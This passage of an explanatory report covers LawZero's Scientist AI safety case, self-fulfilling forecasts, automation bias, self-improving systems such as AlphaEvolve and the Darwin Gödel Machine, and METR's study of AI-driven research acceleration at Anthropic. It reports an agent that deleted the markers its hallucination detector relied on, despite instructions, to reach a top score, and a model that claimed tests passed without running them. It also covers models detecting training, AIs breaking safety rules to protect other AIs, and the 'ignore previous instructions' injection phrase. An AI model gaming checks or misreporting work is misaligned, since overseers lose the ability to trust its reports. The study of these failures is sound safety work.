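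Two further features are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. First, the training objective depends only on a fixed set of data and the prior, never on what happens after the system gives an answer. Second, the rules for Scientist AI forbid engineers to choose between two saved versions by how well they did after release. If the hospital instead kept whichever version of its tool had the most influence on doctors, or was followed by the fewest kidney failures, it would be selecting for answers that change behaviour, and an exaggerated warning might do that better than an accurate one. Engineers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

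The system also keeps no internal memory between questions. This makes it harder to carry out a plan that needs a series of misleading answers, because the system has nowhere to record its progress. The protection is weaker if the surrounding software includes earlier questions and answers in each new question, which Bengio and colleagues allow in their 2026 design.

The inventors have three uses in mind. Scientists could use the system to find explanations and choose experiments. AI researchers could use it to help design more intelligent systems safely. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the risk that an agent's next action would do harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The system would first forecast the patch's likely consequences. The guardrail is the quickest use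 to build, because the 2025 plan is to make an early version by further training an existing language model, while the full system would start from scratch.

### What LawZero has built and proved

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It grew out of Mila, the AI institute he also founded, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments for more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

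The money is for a system still in development. LawZero's main result so far is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It announced the case in July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The case concerns the part of Scientist AI that produces probabilities, now called the Predictor. Ordinary code around the Predictor decides whether to release each answer.

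The designers first write down a harm to avoid. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the Predictor to estimate how likely that harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The code converts each probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount.

This works only if the Predictor estimates harm honestly. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the risk of the harm beyond an acceptable level even with the guardrail in place. They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, when the Predictors are random. Let C be the most by which training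 can multiply that fraction within a band. Then:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is that after training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C × R, and the overall fraction is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C × R either. If R were one in a billion and training could multiply it by up to 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

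Everything therefore depends on whether C and R are small. The paper's case for a small C relies on the isolated training objective, which gives training no direct reason to seek out dangerous Predictors. The paper also proposes a formal condition. Suppose the data and the prior make two futures equally likely, such as a coin landing heads or tails tomorrow. Swapping the labels on those futures throughout should then change nothing about training except the labels. Training that rewarded the Predictor for making the coin land heads would violate this condition. The condition is hard to check by watching a system's behaviour, as the paper admits, and it offers no protection where no such symmetry exists.

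For R, their example is a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 10,000 messages, 100 to each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. This number is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small almost entirely because the example does. A neural network that wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages for that one reason, and the fraction of such networks might be closer to 1% than to 10 to the power of −20,000.

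Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The case also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the data contain no sign that a drug is poisonous, a Predictor that recommends the drug doesn't count as dangerous.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail lets through any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by less than 0.01. If 1,000 answers each raise them by 0.009, and the increases add, the log-odds rise by 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,100. A one-in-a-million risk becomes nearly one in 100, although no single answer broke the rule. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate assumption that someone must check for each use.

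The safety case also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, groups of Predictors that interact, and agents built on top of a Predictor, among other things. It describes what the data-preparation step has to achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. It usefully specifies what would have to be true for a system to be safe, but it does not yet show that a working system is safe.

The experiments listed in LawZero's *Research* don't fill this gap, because they study existing language models. In one, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families while each model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. All the models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Engineers have used one of the two kinds of disturbance during training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to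 detect when it is being trained. Such a model might behave well only during training, which is a reason to worry about current models but provides little evidence about Scientist AI.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a system with no goals can affect the world when people believe it. Suppose the public trusts an AI that forecasts whether a bank will fail this week. If it publishes a probability above 20%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Otherwise, they stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time.

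A forecast that the bank has a 50% chance of failing would be wrong, because it would start a run and push the true probability to 99%. A forecast of 10% would also be wrong, because the true probability would then be 5%. Only forecasts of 5% and 99% would still be correct once everybody had read them. Both are accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the AI should publish, and the choice decides whether the bank survives.

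A training process that scored forecasts after publication could make this worse. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where failure counts as one and survival as zero. The average score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the panic forecast. Training would favour the forecast that ruins the bank, because a bank in a panic is easier to predict. Isolating the training objective removes this incentive, but it doesn't determine which forecast to publish.

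Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way round the problem in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). In their design, a random device erases a small share of the answers, perhaps one in 100, before anyone sees them. The system is scored for accuracy only on the erased answers and receives a constant score on the rest. It therefore cannot raise its score by influencing readers, and its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer. This prediction is counterfactual, because people usually do read the answer. In the bank example, the answer would be 5% if depositors stay calm when they hear nothing.

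The method gives the system no incentive to manipulate anyone, but its answers can still cause harm. Suppose rumours are already going round, and the bank would have a 30% chance of failing even if nobody read the system's forecast. The system honestly answers 30%, but the hospital's treasurer leaks the number, and depositors start a run that raises the true probability to 99%.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested much the same approach, in which the AI would predict what happens in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. A guardrail would also hold back answers that might, say, influence an election. In the 2026 safety case, the Predictor instead works out what would follow from each possible announcement. Ordinary code then chooses among the self-consistent announcements by a written rule, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm. Under that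 rule, the code would publish 5% for the first bank.

Most people would probably approve of that choice. It is still a choice about what happens to the bank, so the complete system now steers events to some extent, although by a rule people can read and change. Saying nothing might not be neutral either, because if depositors know the system withholds answers only when the news is bad, its silence could start the run. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and accept that other situations need a separate analysis.

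### Leaving out the drawback that matters

Karnofsky's tool has to report the likely consequences of what it recommends. This is easy for Google Maps, since drivers care about only a few things. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) objects that plans for harder problems have far too many consequences for anyone to read. The tool has to choose which ones to report, and to choose well it needs to know what people care about. Armstrong made a similar objection to Karnofsky's proposal. Getting knowledge of what people care about into a machine is much of the problem that the tool was supposed to avoid.

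Suppose a pharmacologist asks the hospital's tool to suggest a replacement for one of two drugs that are dangerous together. The tool suggests one that is safe for the kidneys, cheap and easy to obtain. Its report doesn't mention that the drug causes birth defects, because the designers built the tool to report only on kidneys, cost and supply. The tool hasn't deceived anyone, and a careful pharmacologist would check. But if the tool proposed a plan of 10,000 steps that used unfamiliar science, she might not know what to check.

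The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies this objection to Scientist AI. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer could include building an agent to work on cancer. The question is harmless, but anyone who followed that step would build the kind of system that Scientist AI is meant to replace.

Scientist AI partly addresses this problem, because users can ask it directly how likely a plan is to cause a particular harm. Its guardrail checks this before releasing any answer, and if the description of the harm is vague, the system averages over the plausible meanings. The guardrail could stop the cancer plan if the designers thought to list "creating an uncontrolled agent" as a harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI with human values by itself. They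 argue that an imperfect definition will do here because the Predictor isn't trying to get round it. This seems right for a drawback that the list of harms roughly covers, but it doesn't help with one that nobody foresaw.

### Can a predictor pick up goals from people?

Today's language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people have goals. A model that predicts how a frightened or ambitious person would continue a sentence has to reproduce some fear or ambition. *AI Safety* suggests that such imitation could explain some odd behaviour in current models, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. A system can therefore start to act like an agent without being trained towards a goal.

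Imitation also makes answers less reliable. If a model's training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the model learns that people write this, which isn't evidence that it is true. Asking the model for only true statements doesn't solve the problem, since the people it imitates can lie or make mistakes even when they promise to tell the truth.

LawZero's solution is to rewrite the training data. The system may treat direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven statements as facts. It records almost everything else as something a person said, with the source and date. In the safety case's example, the system would store as a fact that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, and would treat the claim itself as an open hypothesis. It would give that hypothesis almost no weight, because a round Earth explains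 far more of the other records. When users ask whether something is true, the system can then answer about the world and doesn't need to guess what somebody would say.

The same method might stop some attacks. Current models sometimes follow the words "ignore previous instructions" when they appear on a web page. Scientist AI would instead record that the page contained them.

It is unknown whether this will work on billions of documents. The software that sorts facts from claims will make errors, and in subjects such as politics there are few direct measurements to learn from. The safety case assumes that the Predictor does not start from an existing language model, but the plan's early version, the guardrail, does start from one and might therefore inherit the habits that the full design is meant to avoid.

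Some risk remains even in the full design, because part of the network could in principle pursue a goal without expressing it in any statement people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues call this problem only partly solved. They expect such a goal to show up in the system's explanations or in a pattern of wrong answers, and they rely on their argument about R to show that a harmful pattern is rare. They also argue that a good Predictor would retain enough information to forecast the next word of a human text, so anyone could get the imitation back by asking the right questions.

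### When people stop checking

The argument for safety also depends on people rejecting bad answers, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

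| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the experts were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If the hospital's pharmacologists did equally well, they would miss about 11 of every 20 errors in the tool's list.

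Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group. For one task, they chose a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong but that a careful reader of the interviews and spreadsheets could solve. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 60% and 70% in the two groups that had GPT-4.

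Both studies are three years old, and current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may not be much easier to catch. A pharmacologist who has seen the tool get 500 pairs right has less reason to read the files on the 501st, and will be out of practice when she does.

Scientist AI's supporters could reply that it gives probabilities and explanations, so users can see when to be suspicious. Honest probabilities probably do help, but the evidence on explanations is less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Changing the procedure seems more promising. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by requiring them to decide for themselves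 before seeing its advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but users gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best, so a busy hospital might well switch them off.

### Correct answers in the wrong hands

An AI that gives accurate information about drug interactions can help a doctor avoid a poisonous combination or help a murderer find one. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues list weapons, propaganda and election manipulation among the possible misuses of Scientist AI. They also accept Tallinn's old point that a user can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by querying it in a loop.

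They suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to judge whether a question or its answer is too risky. When the system guards an agent, they add, it needs to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find a way round it. No such checker can be perfect. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe will be wrong about some of them. For any such program, one can construct an agent that runs the program on itself, then makes a harmless request if the verdict is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if it is "safe".

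The proof is less damaging to guardrails than it sounds. If the checker calls this agent unsafe, that is a false alarm, and a hospital can tolerate some of those. A sufficiently cautious checker may therefore block every dangerous agent, but it will also block some useful ones. *AI Safety* recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, which makes sense if every checker has faults.

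None of this stops someone who has a copy of the system and removes the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone can't deal with misuse, and call for laws, regulation and international treaties.

### What better design can fix

Design can best address the objections about how a system arrives at its answers. An isolated training objective removes the reward for causing a bank run, and separating facts from claims should make the system less likely to imitate people with goals. It is not yet clear whether LawZero can do both in a large and useful system, but engineers can work on that. They can also reduce the danger of omissions by having the system check every answer against a long list of harms, although the list will only contain harms that somebody thought of.

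Someone must still decide whether to publish a forecast that will affect what it predicts, however the AI produced it. Over-reliance depends more on how the hospital organises its work than on the AI, and people may check a more accurate tool less. Misuse could also get worse as the design improves, because more accurate answers are more useful to everyone who gets them, including people who misuse them.

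## How does an AI optimise itself, and how much has that gained so far?

A self-optimising AI repeatedly proposes a change to itself, tests the changed version with the evaluator, and keeps the change only if the score goes up.

Suppose the hospital's drug-search system has to get as many as possible of 500 known dangerous pairs into the top 1,000 on its list. The current method gets 310. The system drafts a version that gives more weight to recent records and gets 324, so that version becomes the current method. The next draft ignores patients over 80 and gets only 298, so the system discards it. This process works without an explanation of why a change helps. Even if only one draft in 50 is an improvement, a computer that tests 200 drafts a night will find about four improvements each night.

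Some of those improvements will be luck, because a draft may happen to suit these 500 pairs but do no better on pairs nobody has found yet. Careful engineers therefore set aside a second group of known pairs that the loop never uses, and measure the final gain on those.

Useful changes are easier to find for a neural network's parameters than for computer code. When the loop adjusts parameters, it can use calculus to work out which way to nudge each number to reduce the error. Code allows no such calculation, and altering a single character can break it, so programs that rewrote code at random mostly produced useless changes. Language models have made the loop much more practical because they suggest changes that a competent programmer might try.

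### Changing only after a proof

A test shows only that a change helped on that test. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a stricter approach in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with axioms, statements it takes as given, about its hardware, its original code, what its makers know about its surroundings, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well it is doing. Part of the code, the proof searcher, goes through possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular rewrite will increase utility. The machine then makes that rewrite. The user chooses the utility function, so a person sets the evaluator, though the machine may change everything else. In a later essay, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber points out that a rewrite may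 destroy the proof searcher itself if the machine can prove that doing so is worthwhile.

Requiring proof should also keep the Gödel machine from getting stuck with a method that no small change improves when a very different method would be much better. This can happen to a loop that keeps whatever scores higher. Before the Gödel machine makes a rewrite, it has to prove that continuing to search for another would not be more useful. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal.

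But hardly any useful changes can be proved to be improvements. The hospital's system could perhaps prove that a new sorting routine produces the same list in half the time, but not that a new formula will find more dangerous pairs, because that depends on what drugs do inside people's bodies, and nobody has a full set of axioms for that. If the axioms are wrong, the proofs are worthless. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version of the machine was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. Even then, engineers made progress by dropping the demand for proof and testing each change instead.

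### Three systems that rely on tests

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Zahavy criticised for needing a score, improves programs other than itself. A user gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. Language models rewrite some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best of the correct ones go into a database that supplies programs for the next round.

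AlphaEvolve also has ways to avoid getting stuck, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). It can run several separate populations of programs, called islands, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. A weaker program may then survive long enough to lead to a good one.

People still have to work out what the system should look for. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. The mathematical experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They understood many details of what they wanted only when they saw early results.

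*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. When Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025, it reported that one of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also said AlphaEvolve had made one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, but if they are right, AlphaEvolve has slightly sped up the training of the model it runs on.

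The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running programs. It changes its own code but leaves the language model unchanged. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it write a modified copy of itself, and tests the copy on programming problems. The system archives any copy that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, and discards the rest.

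The researchers chose the problems, many of which were real faults in open-source software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports that the share the agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark. Newer language models have since beaten both scores, but the gain is still large for a system that could change only the code around its model. Part of the gain came from better editing tools.

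The machine did worse in a test where the agent that wrote the modifications never changed. This suggests that the improved agents had become better at making improvements, so the process was recursive to some extent. But the machine couldn't alter the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents.

Choosing parents is hard because the highest-scoring agent may not produce the best descendants. Suppose one agent solves 40% of the problems and its descendants never do any better, while another solves 35% and its descendants reach 50%. A search that relied on the agents' own scores would favour the first. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that rates an agent by how its whole line of descendants performs. Other recent systems, including Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the improvement procedure as well.

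*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that changed the parameters of a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters. The system ran post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a model that has already learned from a large body of text. After four rounds without human intervention, it scored within one point of the best human submission on the same benchmark. During the run, it also revised its own rules about what to accept as evidence, in ways its operator would not have prescribed.

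This is impressive, but it is one success with one base model on one benchmark, and a set of components checked in advance limited what the system could try. The paper does not present the result as a sign that recursive self-improvement is close to solved. The process would be recursive only if the improved model were also better at running the next round of post-training, which a benchmark score doesn't show.

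People supplied the final test of success for all three systems. Even with such a test, a system can sometimes raise its score without getting better at the task.

### When improvement feeds on itself

A self-optimisation loop can produce gains for years without speeding up. It speeds up only if each round takes less time than the one before.

Suppose the first round takes 12 months and makes AI research 1.2 times as fast. If the second round needs the same amount of research, it takes 12 / 1.2 = 10 months. If every round brings the same speed-up, the third takes about 8.3 months, the fourth 6.9 and so on. The total for endless rounds is:

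12 + 12/1.2 + 12/1.2² + … = 12 / (1 − 1/1.2) = 72 months

An unlimited number of rounds would therefore fit into six years. The 50th would take a little over an hour and the 100th less than half a second, which couldn't happen. The rounds would shorten this way only if every part of a round could shrink without limit, but real rounds include building data centres, training large models and waiting for experiments to finish. If three of the original 12 months can't shrink, no round will take less than three months, so progress will approach a limit of four times its original pace.

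The sum also assumes that each round needs the same amount of research and brings the same speed-up. If the easy improvements come first, later rounds may take longer, and progress will slow even though the AI is still getting better.

| Length of later rounds | Tenth round | First ten rounds together | Endless rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1.2 as long as the one before | 2.3 months | 5 years | Fit into 6 years |
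| The same, but three months of each round can't shrink | 4.7 months | 6.3 years | Never finish |
| All 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | Never finish |
| 1.2 times as long as the one before | 5.2 years | 26 years | Never finish |

The total time depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. Suppose the first round took 12 months and each later round were only 1% shorter than the one before, the same proportion that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training. The tenth round would still take about 11 months, and an infinite series of rounds would take 12 / 0.01 = 1,200 months in total, or a century.

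*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a diagram in which arrows connect the quantities that affect each other. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the other rises by 1%. Some chains of arrows form loops. In this model, whether AI progress speeds up overall depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

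In the simplest loop, better AI speeds up research and more research makes AI better. Suppose that doubling AI's capability makes research 1.8 times as fast, but that each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes 1.5 / 1.8 = 1/1.2 as long as the one before, as in the six-year example. As elasticities, a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research by about 0.85%, and 1% more accumulated research makes AI about 1.7% better. The loop keeps accelerating because the product of these elasticities, about 1.45, is above one.

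If doubling the capability made research only 1.25 times as fast, each doubling would take 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2 times as long as the one before, so progress would slow down. The product of the elasticities would be about 0.55. AI would still speed up research, but not enough to make up for the research getting harder.

Money creates another loop, since better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. However, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate had risen.

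In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from existing data and concluded that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. The data are thin, and the paper lists measurements the economists would like AI companies to publish. They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, because AI might get better at optimising benchmarks for AI research without getting better at other valuable work.

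### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

Two months later, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published a much closer look at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

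Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, and how much code its teams were writing. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic excluded some especially sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld a few pieces of information.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast this number rose before and after October 2025. It rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. After considering other evidence as well, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but said a true figure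 of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at a model called Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

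Something other than AI could have caused the faster pace. METR was confident that computing power for training had not started to grow faster, which removes one obvious explanation. Its rough guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR stressed that the 80% is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

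Anthropic staff gave far higher estimates in informal polls. Those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a company doesn't speed up twelvefold just because its engineers do, since much of the work may be waiting for experiments to finish running on computers.

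Another estimate of the gain uses the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, found that every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. One common formula raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding makes up a third of the job, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research.

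The assumption about quality is doubtful, because a language model can easily write 300 lines where a person would have written 100. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with him and that only Claude had checked the mathematics.

Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, took out "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It added that much of the withheld evidence has several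 plausible interpretations and that its own researchers did not fully agree about it.

Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not just finding what it had been looking for.

### Is the acceleration likely to continue?

The doubling may be partly due to the starting point, since Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as METR itself warned. For example, if the index had risen by ten points a year and then by 19, the ratio would be 1.9, but if a more normal earlier rate were 13 points, it would be only about 1.5. The index also concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other tasks. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently.

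The pace can also change because people invent a better technique. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the original index, found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. They first appeared in 2024, so they can't easily explain a change that dates from October 2025, but they show that progress can speed up without AI doing the research.

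Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, gave a more general reason for doubt in a 2018 essay for the European Parliament. He argued that the time needed to test an AI grows exponentially as the AI becomes more intelligent. If so, testing would eventually slow self-improvement, however quickly the system came up with changes. The successes so far fit this argument fairly well, since AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine worked on problems where a computer could score each attempt automatically. A hospital, by contrast, might have to follow patients for years to find out whether a new AI gave better medical advice.

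Bentley's argument is weaker for AI research, where many of the tests are also programs. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed much of the analysis, so others can't easily judge whether METR missed something.

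METR's results are compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loops can't yet sustain an acceleration. If AI assistants cut a round from 12 months to six, and later assistants are no more helpful, every later round will also take six months, so the pace will double once and then stay constant. A self-sustaining acceleration requires each new model to speed up research by more than the research gets harder, and one doubling is too little evidence to show whether that will happen.

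Some forecasters nevertheless expect it soon. Anthropic rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's estimate that, if the trend continues, Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research could be almost fully automatic by the end of that year. This seems possible, but the estimate extrapolates a long way from six months of a company's ratings of its own work, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

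### The loop can run through people

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing entirely on its own, though there were signs that this might soon change. Anthropic also rated AI as at least a collaborator in more than 90% of its AI research, but found that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area it measured.

The largest measured speed-up came from the company getting better at improving AI, not from a machine rewriting itself, which answers Salvaggio's question about the "self" in self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that AI taking a larger part in research is not enough to show that the improvement is recursive, because the gains from one cycle must also increase the capacity for the next.

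An analysis tool could serve the same purpose. Suppose an AI company's tool analyses the records of past training runs and finds that models did worse when their training included a certain collection of web pages. A researcher reads the tool's report, checks a few examples and leaves those pages out of the next run. The next model is better, though the researcher, not the tool, decided on the change and made it.

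Suppose this kind of analysis used to take four months of a 12-month round, and the tool reduces it to one. The round now takes nine months. If the company keeps the same tool, later rounds will also take nine months, with no further gain. But the company will probably build its next tool on its newest model. If that tool cuts the time again, improvements in AI are speeding up further improvements, even though no system has modified itself. Scientist AI could have this effect too, since Bengio and colleagues want AI researchers to use it to design more intelligent systems.

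People limit how fast such a loop can go. If researchers need two months in every round to read reports, argue about them and choose what to try, each round will take at least two months, however good the tools become. A company in a hurry would have a reason to shorten that time by letting the AI make more of the decisions.

A ban on self-modifying AI would therefore not be enough to stop AI from speeding up its own development. How much an analysis tool contributes to that depends largely on what people use it to study. The hospital's list of dangerous drugs can save lives without making the next AI easier to build, but a similar program that analyses the records of an AI company's experiments might help the company build its next AI months sooner.

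## What can go wrong when an AI changes itself?

The hospital's self-optimising drug search keeps any change that raises its count of confirmed dangerous pairs. The count is only a stand-in for patients' wellbeing, which is what the pharmacologists care about.

### A higher score without better results

Suppose the system may submit 100 drug pairs a month, and a panel of pharmacologists confirms a pair when it finds a convincing mechanism or a clear laboratory result. At first the panel confirms 20 pairs a month, 15 of them new to doctors. The system then rewrites its search to favour pairs in which one drug blocks the enzyme CYP3A4. Textbooks explain how such drugs cause interactions, so the panel can confirm most of these pairs in minutes. It now confirms 80 pairs a month, but only two of them are new to doctors.

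Every confirmed pair is dangerous, but the system has learned to propose pairs that are easy to confirm. If the hospital counted only new pairs, the system might submit one discovery a dozen times, with a dozen nearly identical painkillers. Testing each change on a separate set of known pairs would expose changes that scored well by luck, but it wouldn't help much with this problem, because the pairs doctors already know also tend to be easy to confirm.

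Something more blatant happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) tried to use it to fix a fault in the language model it ran on. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To catch this, the researchers' code added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points.

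One agent got the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't fixed the fault. It had removed the code that added the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. Another agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault, so keeping only the highest-scoring agent would have meant discarding the one that had made real progress.

The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents. When they left it visible, this kind of gaming happened more often. Hiding the code seems to help, but it didn't prevent the case with the markers, which people caught by reading the agent's changes.

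The machine's main results are much less suspicious, because some of the improvement carried over to tests it had not optimised for. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot problems, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An agent optimised on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, rising from 20% to 24.5%, while direct optimisation on SWE-bench had reached 50%. Part of that difference may be legitimate specialisation, since the two benchmarks contain different kinds of task.

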